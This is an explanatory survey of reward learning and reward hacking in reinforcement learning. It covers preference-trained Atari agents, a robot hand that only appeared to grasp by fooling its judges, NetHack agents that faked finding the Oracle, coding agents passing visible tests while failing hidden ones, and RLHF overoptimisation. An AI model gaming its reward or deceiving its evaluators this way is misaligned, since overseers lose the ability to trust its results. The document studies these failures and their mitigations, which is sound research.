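The researchers also trained an Enduro agent to do something the score discourages, by preferring clips in which its car stayed level with the others. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent kept almost exactly level with moving cars for much of an episode, although changes in the background confused it. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences*, uses this example to show that feedback need not match the game's normal reward.

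In Enduro, an agent scores well by passing cars, but the designers wanted this agent not to pass them. Even a perfectly calculated score would have been the wrong reward. The learned reward model had faults, as the trouble with backgrounds shows, but it matched the designers' intention better than the score did. A learned reward therefore need not be an imperfect copy of the score.

The score was also useless for evaluating this agent, so the researchers judged it by watching it drive. They did the same with a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task that had no score. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

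### The hand that seemed to grasp

Watching an agent is not always enough to judge it. In another task, a person compared clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues explain that this worked because the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

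A reward model could predict these judgements perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the judges were mistaken about what they had seen. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. The judges and the researchers both wanted a real grasp, so the problem was not a disagreement about what the agent should do.

### Four sources of error

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues ran a larger study with nine Atari games. Six had appeared in the earlier experiments, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are difficult because an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns anything. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded games and then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons.

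When such an agent gets a low score, any of four things may have gone wrong:

1. The reward model may fit the comparisons badly.
2. The agent may fail to maximise the reward that the model predicts.
3. The judge may make mistakes.
4. The judge may want something different from what the score rewards.

A program that judges by the score makes no mistakes and has no other aims, so only the first two remain. Ibarz and colleagues therefore used a program for most of their experiments. With the program as judge, the reward models tracked the score reasonably well in most games.

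Even so, agents trained on these models usually scored less than agents trained directly on the score:

| Game | Average score after training on the learned reward | Average score after training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
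| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. An agent trained on the score gets feedback at every step, while the judge's comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the other agent's play. They expect that an agent given the score on only 1 percent of its steps would do very badly.

Comparisons also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. A judge gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. The model can learn the difference only if it also sees clips with values in between. This limitation contributed to the poor result in Seaquest, where bringing divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting enemies.

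Agents did clearly worse with human judges than with the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To find out how much of this came from the judges' mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the program give wrong answers at various rates. People had made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. Error rates in that range had little effect in most games but lowered performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes explain part of the poor result there.

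The people also judged play by standards other than the score. They penalized death in Montezuma's Revenge, which made the agent passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. The agent could then gain reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

### Endless rallies and frozen reward models

Both studies tested what happens when no new judgments are collected. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some of their Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program had made these comparisons from the score, so human error cannot explain the behaviour. The early clips showed only how a beginner plays, and the reward model learned only part of what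 the score rewards.

In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs after all the comparisons had been collected, froze them so that they no longer updated, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A fully trained model might be expected to make learning easier, since it gives sensible rewards from the first step.

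In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the actual score collapsed. The new agents had found behaviour that the model rated highly but the game did not reward. Anyone who watched only the predicted reward would have thought training was going very well.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the judge has compared. But reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever the model rates most highly, including behaviour whose reward it overestimates. If the judge keeps comparing clips, the new behaviour soon appears among them. The judge marks it down, the model lowers its predictions, and training pushes the agent towards different behaviour.

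Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily even when judging continued, especially if the judge made many mistakes. Ordinary training also kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 of the agent's steps at a time, and human judges supplied new comparisons only about every six hours. Updates were frequent enough for these agents, but a faster learner might find and exploit a fault before the next batch of comparisons arrived.

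Continued judging is also limited to correcting faults that the judge can see. It would have caught the endless rallies in Pong, which look wrong to anyone who knows the game, but not the false grasp, because each new clip would have misled the judge in the same way.

### The top of the ladder

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* re-examines the behavior of these Atari agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned model had rewarded it for reaching a place from which success was likely, and the agent could stand there indefinitely but collect the key only once. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him.

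A small error in the learned reward can cause this, as an invented example shows. An agent waits in an ordinary place for 100 steps on average, passes through an intermediate place where it loses 1 point, and then reaches a goal worth 20 points, after which it returns to the start. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate place +1 instead of −1, a full round earns 21 predicted points, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate place earns 1 predicted point per step. The agent therefore stays there and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

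The paper traces such errors to the way people choose. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if the player has achieved nothing yet. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the person is only adding up the reward within each clip, so it counts the promise of later reward as reward already received. If people judge single moves by how promising the resulting position is, a model trained on enough of their comparisons will rate positions entirely by their promise.

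This probably doesn't fully explain the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, which seem to have come from runs in which a program judged the clips. The program counted only the points within each clip, not any that might follow. But because it compared clips of 25 steps, its judgments didn't show which step had earned the points, so a model can give some of the credit to the steps just before the reward. Ibarz and colleagues say this kind of imprecise timing made their models exploitable.

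The paper's account fits its human judges better. People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and agents trained on the resulting reward models got stuck repeating behaviour that led nowhere. Two different causes can therefore produce the same fault. The bicycle that circled its starting point had this fault too, but in that case the designers themselves had written a reward for a means to the goal.

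### Judging people by the score

Both studies measure success by the score, so a person who disagrees with the score counts as wrong. Ibarz and colleagues call a reward model perfectly aligned if its predictions fall on a straight line when plotted against the score.

By that definition, the judges who penalised death produced a misaligned reward model. Yet the researchers had made a similar change themselves. They hid the end of each game from the agent and, in every game except Pong, had the program that acted as judge apply a penalty when a game ended. That program was supposed to represent the score, but it penalised losing more than the score did.

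People's preferences are not always a better standard. The judges who favoured hitting the ball in Pong presumably did not want an agent to drop it on purpose, and those who penalised death probably did not want a character that hardly moves. Their aims were sensible, but their separate judgements added up to a reward that did not serve those aims. Experts' hand-written rewards had a similar problem in the experiment with food and water.

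An agent could therefore score low either because it failed to do what its judges wanted or because doing what they wanted lost it points. Researchers could try to distinguish these cases by showing the judges the finished agents and asking which plays best, but neither study reports doing this for the standard Atari games. The studies are good evidence of how well a reward model can recover a known scoring rule from a few thousand comparisons, but they don't show whether the scoring rule or the people came closer to the intended outcome.

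### A reward model built from a language model's judgements

A language model can also be the judge. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Meta's Llama 2 to build a learned reward for NetHack, a game that describes many events in short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages and picked the one in each pair that showed better play, or neither. The researchers trained a small network on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, then froze it and used it to reward agents.

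Agents trained on this learned reward alone achieved higher NetHack scores than agents trained on the score. Agents trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues had instructed Llama 2 to prefer play that maximises the score, so the learned reward had the same target as the score but was easier to learn from. They think it was easier because it rewards events that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, long before the agent earns any points.

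Opening a door is only a means to an end, so an agent could have become stuck on it like the one on the ladder. The researchers guarded against this by dividing the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns 1/8 of the original reward and the third 1/27. However often a message appears, its rewards add up to at most about 1.2 times the first one. When the researchers removed this rule, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that their controls did not let them use.

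The two rewards also led to different styles of play. Agents trained on the score hurried deeper into the dungeon before they were strong enough to survive there. Agents trained on the learned reward stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. The score-trained agents killed their own pet in 99.4 percent of games, because killing it earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the learned reward killed their pet in 33.4 percent of games, though this varied a lot between runs. Most players would not kill a pet unless the game forced them to, so here the learned reward came closer than the score to what people want.

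But this depended on the instructions. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer combat, the resulting reward model began to favour attacking the pet.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The best-known result from this work is on the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. A hand-written check in the NetHack Learning Environment gave an agent a reward of 50 for finding her. No agent had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human demonstrations. Agents that combined this reward with the learned one found her about 30 percent of the time, although Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 percent.

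Klissarov and colleagues observed that these agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters. The agent would approach a monster without attacking it and try to stay alive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The check tested whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

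Both kinds of reward were involved, but the researchers also changed each of them separately, which helps to show where the fault lay:

| Learned reward | Check | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Made no meaningful progress |
| Llama 2 with the usual instructions | Original | Hallucinated the Oracle on the first level |
| Llama 2 with reworded instructions | Original | Went down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
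| Llama 2 with the usual instructions | Corrected: the agent must not be hallucinating | Found the real Oracle, but less often |

The last row is the best evidence that the written check was at fault. The researchers kept the same method for the learned reward and added one condition to the check, and agents then did what the task was meant to require. The weights also support this, because for this task the researchers multiplied the check's reward by 10 and the learned reward by 0.1. One success therefore added 500, while a message rated one standard deviation above average added 0.1, so an agent would need 5,000 such messages to match one false sighting of the Oracle.

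The learned reward still contributed to the cheating. Agents trained on the check alone never discovered the trick, apparently because they lacked the skills to survive and fight that the learned reward provided. Whether agents cheated also depended on the exact form of the learned reward, since rewording the instructions to Llama 2 was enough to send them down the dungeon instead. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that cause no trouble separately can produce bad behaviour together.

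That description slightly understates the check's fault. The fault was there from the start, like the lagoon in CoastRunners, but the check caused no trouble when used alone because no agent trained on it was good enough to exploit it.

### Using a learned reward to screen a written one

If a learned reward can be sounder than a written one, it might also help detect the written one's errors. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tried this in small test worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In one, an agent is meant to earn 1 point per step for a diamond in the goal area and lose 1 point per step for a rock, but the world contains a switch that makes the written reward give 10 points for each rock.

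The researchers first train a reward model in a version of the world without the switch, where it learns that rocks are bad. In the full version, the agent eventually receives 10 points for a rock where the model predicted −1. Before the agent learns from this experience, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then tests both copies using a frozen version of the agent's current reward estimates. The copy trained with the experience starts to favour rocks, which the frozen estimates rate as bad, so the program discards the experience.

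Freezing the reward model is useful here because it stops the new reward from changing the standard that the program uses to test it. After the test, the reward model resumes learning from the experience the program has accepted.

Across four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this safeguard did about as well as agents trained directly on the intended reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. But the reward model first needs examples of play without reward hacking. For the robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the fault. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues had to build versions without the loophole, which a designer can do only after finding the loophole.

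## Errors in the rule and errors in the estimate

A learned reward model could detect the rock switch because its faults differed from those of the written reward. A written reward goes wrong when its rule doesn't capture the intended outcome. A learned reward model can have the same fault if the target it learned to predict has it, and it can also predict that target inaccurately.

Let U stand for how much the designer values a behaviour. R is the standard that researchers train a reward model to predict, and r̂ ("r-hat") is the model's prediction. In the Atari experiments, R was the score when a program compared the clips, and the judges' own preferences when people did. The gap between what the designer wants and what the agent trains on then splits in two:

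U − r̂ = (U − R) + (R − r̂).

The first bracket is the error in the rule, and the second is the error in the estimate. An agent that trains directly on a score receives R itself, so the second bracket is zero. An agent that trains on a learned reward model faces both errors.

### Three couriers

In Parcel Street, one courier serves every house, another sets the same parcel down at the first house 20 times, and a third carries a parcel from door to door without setting it down. In this example, the designer values each house served at the number of points the rule gives for its parcel. A program compares clips by the written rule, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. In the clips, couriers stood at doors with parcels just before they earned points, so the model overrates the third courier by 90 points. It underrates the first by 5 and the second by 10.

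| What the courier does | Value to the designer (U) | Error in the rule only (R) | Error in the estimate only | Both errors (r̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves each house once | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Sets one parcel down 20 times | 10 | 200 | 0 | 190 |
| Carries a parcel from door to door | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Winner | Serves each house | Repeats | Carries | Repeats |

An agent trained on the score would deliver to the same house repeatedly. If the designer corrected the rule to award points only once per house, but the learned reward model kept the same errors, an agent trained on the model would carry its parcel around forever. More comparisons would reduce the model's errors, but even a model that matched the uncorrected rule perfectly would give the highest reward to the courier that repeats its delivery.

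A learned reward has a second source of error, but this doesn't make it worse overall, because R need not be the score. In Enduro, where the car was meant to keep level with the others, R was the judges' preferences, which were much closer to the intended outcome than the score was.

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp is an example of an error in the rule, because the judges approved of the wrong thing. The collapse of agents trained on frozen reward models came mostly from an error in the estimate.

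### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a policy by one reward function could make it worse by another. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under reward functions R₁ and R₂. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

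Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy rewards.

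That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions by chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case. The second case is of little practical use, since a designer who could write a proxy that ranked every policy correctly would not need one.

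The proof rests on the fact that an expected return is a weighted sum. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

A reward function gives a fixed amount for each type of visit. If two reward functions differ in the relative amounts they give, some exchange of visits raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. For example, the cleaning robot could clean the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, which adds 0.1 to the proxy and takes 0.1 from the owner's value. A robot that already cleans each room some of the time can always make such an exchange. The only harmless differences between reward functions are those that never affect the ranking of policies, such as a change of scale or potential-based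 shaping.

The theorem still applies when the only policies allowed are those within a fixed margin of the best return, or those that are almost free of randomness, because both sets leave room for small changes in probability.

If the set of policies is finite, however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One way to find one is to change the reward function gradually into its opposite and stop at the first tie between two policies. Policies must tie before they can swap places, so no pair has swapped yet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they did, every pair would tie at once and the reward would be constant. Even with this condition, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and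 the one a designer has written may still be hackable.

The proof holds regardless of where the two reward functions came from. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and the same reasoning applies to a game's score. They also apply it to any reward for a narrow task when that reward is compared with people's broader values.

This definition is strict, however, because a single disagreement of any size makes a pair hackable, even if no training run would find it. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, but such a policy would still count. Laidlaw and colleagues find the definition too restrictive and start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy.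 Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition also covers both written and learned rewards.

### Nine written proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether agents find such disagreements. They trained agents on nine hand-written proxies in four simulations. Each simulation also had a second hand-written function, which they called the true reward and used only for evaluation.

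| Simulation | What the agent controls | Proxies | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The acceleration of a few self-driving cars | 4 | 3 |
| COVID-19 response | How strict social distancing is | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari) | A plane flying over a river | 2 | 0 |
| Diabetes care | A patient's insulin doses | 1 | 1 |

Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used one measure in place of another, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measured only part of the area that mattered.

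In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which can raise the average. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second when the car merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 speed up to 22, and the average rises to 20.9, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

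The researchers varied the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. For four of the nine proxies, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. These falls were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

All the proxies except average speed on the merging road correlated positively with the true reward, but hacking still occurred. A correlation covers only the situations that a particular policy meets, and training can lead the agent into others. The correlation was usually lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training, though still high.

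A crude proxy can also work, as one did in Riverraid. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and so scored more. But some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward under the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, although the study's summary doesn't list that proxy as a failure.

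In the diabetes simulation, whether an agent that puts health before money succeeds depends on the choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient short of money. Their proxy was the medical risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and their true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved in hospital visits. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused the simulation, they made health the true reward and used a reward that emphasised the cost of insulin as the proxy.

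### What later work confirmed and revised

The basic finding has held up. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on one proxy reward in each of the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations, with five runs per setting. In traffic, the base policy of human-like driving earned a true reward of −2,280, while agents trained on average speed earned −57,380. Agents in the other two simulations also earned less true reward than their base policies.

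The claim that more capable agents hack more has less consistent support. Some experiments with language models support it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the hacking rate after training was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no clear trend, with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learning to exploit a weak grader at comparable rates. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the largest still hacked in 11.9 percent of cases under the better of two reward designs.

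In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models again did better, with a smaller gap between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests, but the gap was never zero. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

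Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it can't write a large program whose parts work together. That probably explains part of the conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings. Greater ability helps an agent both find a loophole and do the task properly. In the traffic simulation even small networks could merge, so agents used extra ability to exploit the loophole, while in *SpecBench* the main difficulty was solving the task honestly.

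An agent's earlier training, as well as its size, can affect whether it exploits a flawed proxy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight ready-made language models on such a proxy, and only two learned to exploit it. After a preliminary phase of supervised training, all the models tested went from almost never exploiting the proxy to doing so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them peaked at rates of 80 to 90 percent. Pan and colleagues saw similarly sudden changes, but between networks of different sizes rather than during training.

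### A check before training

A designer can look for differences between the reward and the intended goal before training anything. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. A robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover the patch with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of floor cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts patches delivered to the bin.

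Osei first wrote two policies by hand. The exploiting policy covers whatever dirt it stands on, and the honest policy takes dirt to the bin. Both ran for 40 steps in each of 20 random layouts.

| Policy | Average proxy reward (maximum 24) | Average true reward (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The two policies earn nearly the same proxy reward, with the exploiting one earning slightly more. Covering dirt with the rug also takes a single action, while delivering it takes a sequence of them, so a learner will probably discover covering first. Osei then trained an agent on the proxy with shaping rewards. The agent finished with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

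The same comparison works for any reward. The designer writes or records one behaviour that does the task and one that cheats, then calculates the reward for each. OpenAI's team could have steered the boat around the lagoon by hand and compared its score with the score for finishing the course. *HARVE* (2026) ran a similar test on eight learned reward models, using pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was written to exploit the model. On average, each model scored the good answer higher in between 68 and 84 percent of pairs. In a category called hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21 percent.

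A reward can pass this test and still be hackable, because designers can try only the exploits they think of. In a very small world, a program can calculate the best policy instead. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, does this for a grid with pits. With a reward of 20 for falling into a pit, the best policy was to head for the nearest one, and agents learned to do this in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, agents also ended up in the pit, but the best policy avoided it. In that case the reward was sound, but the agents had not learned enough. The researchers at first mistook this result for reward hacking.

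The check also doesn't predict when an agent will find the exploit. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of sampled attempts exploit the reward. A model that cheats more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach that point sooner, and the same starting model can reach it at very different times under different training settings.

Osei's repair subtracted 2 for each patch the robot covered, and for dirt it was still carrying at the end. In this world, a patch that no longer looks dirty must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. The proxy therefore rises by the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalised events account for the whole gap between the proxy and the true reward. The retrained agent covered nothing and delivered two patches.

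Half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Osei says the new policy abandoned no dirt, but its one penalised event means that it ended the episode still carrying some. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the sensor counts 20 clean cells at the start and covering two patches makes 22, not the reported 23.

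### Treating a written reward as evidence

Osei could penalise the rug because the exploit was already known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot to cope with situations its designer had not thought of, such as the lava that was missing from Alice's plans. Their method, inverse reward design, works backwards from the written reward to the rewards the designer might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

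probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the true value of the behaviour that the designer's reward produces in those situations, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. With β = 1, a designer is about 7.4 times as likely to write one reward as another whose behaviour is worth 2 points less. The robot uses this to work out how probable each of a range of candidate true rewards is, given the reward it received.

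Alice's situations contained no lava, so what she wrote is equally probable whether she would hate lava, love it or not care. Suppose reaching a target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while the detour takes 8 steps.

| What lava might be worth to Alice (invented numbers) | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
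| 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still drives through the lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In one test of inverse reward design, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava was added to 5 percent of the cells afterwards. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another test, modelled on the boat race, two sensors gave matching readings during training but not later, just as points stop matching winning once there is a loophole. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

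A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates, and the experiments covered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one.

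For CoastRunners, the result would depend on which situations the agent believes the designer considered. If OpenAI's team had only ordinary racing in mind, the score is equally good evidence that they valued points and that they valued progress, and a cautious agent would look for behaviour that serves both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the written reward leads to roughly the best behaviour in the training environment. If the agent assumes that the team had examined the whole game, including the lagoon, the score would therefore be evidence that they wanted the boat to circle.

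### Comparing written and learned rewards

| | Written reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | People can read the rule but may not foresee what it rewards | People have to test the model on examples |
| Unfamiliar situations | The rule still applies, but leaves out what its writer left out | Predictions may be arbitrary |
| Visibility of failure | The score rises, and someone has to watch the agent | Predicted reward rises, but new judgements can reveal errors in the estimate |
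| Means of repair | Change the rule or the environment | Collect more comparisons or change the judges' instructions |

Being able to read a rule is less of an advantage than it seems, since most of Booth and colleagues' participants misjudged rewards made of only four numbers. But once someone suspects a particular behaviour, a readable rule does allow an exact calculation, like the one for the lagoon.

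The contrast is weaker in unfamiliar situations than the table suggests, because many written rewards depend on learned parts. Alice wrote her rule by hand, but it relied on a trained classifier to identify the terrain. When the robot reached lava, the classifier's output was meaningless, and the rule still worked as written on that output.

Failure is hard to see with either kind of reward if people look only at the number that training increases. Pan and colleagues tried to detect it automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tried scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

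The repair depends on where the fault lies. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which designers have to rewrite, from a loosely constrained environment, where they have to fix a bug or block an escape route. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, and the lagoon in CoastRunners could count as either fault. Collecting more comparisons for a learned model corrects only the error in the estimate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrected written rewards in Pan and colleagues' simulations using comparisons generated by a program, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in their comparisons.

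Another remedy leaves the reward alone and limits how far the agent may depart from a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r,

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. D measures how differently the new policy distributes its visits to states and actions, and both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. If D is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If D is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

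The formula holds for written and learned rewards, but the limit has to apply to the situations the agent reaches as well as to its actions. In the diabetes simulation, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Limiting differences in actions alone didn't improve on the base policy's true reward of −72,600. Limiting differences in the situations reached raised the true reward to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward.

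## Language models: learned reward models and automatic checks

Developers of language models also limit how far training can move a policy from a trusted starting point, because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Many developers now also train on automatic checks, which are programs that mark an answer right or wrong. These checks are much like game scores.

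### Training on a learned reward

When a language model answers a question, the model is the policy, the question is its observation and the answer is the episode. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three usual stages of training:

1. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, which produces the starting model.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.
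3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

In the third stage, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training reward for an answer is then

r̂ − λ × ln(π / π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's rating, π is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained model gives it once in 50. The ratio is 20, and its logarithm is about 3, so with λ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

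The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The penalty grows as the model drifts, which pulls the model back. The bonus has no such effect, and one model trained with it got much worse as training continued.

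The penalty discourages all changes to the starting model, including improvements. It also doesn't correct the starting model's faults, because an answer that the trained model gives as often as the starting model does incurs no penalty.

### The first systematic measurement

Overoptimisation means optimising an imperfect reward past the point where doing so helps. Researchers had often seen it in language models but had seldom measured it carefully, because that takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of people to make these judgements.

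Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, as their "gold" model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

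They used reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

If d is the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

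reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

A larger α means optimisation helps more at first, and a larger β means the harm sets in sooner. Both coefficients depend on the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A distance of 2 means a KL of 4, or about 148 answers per question.

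| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
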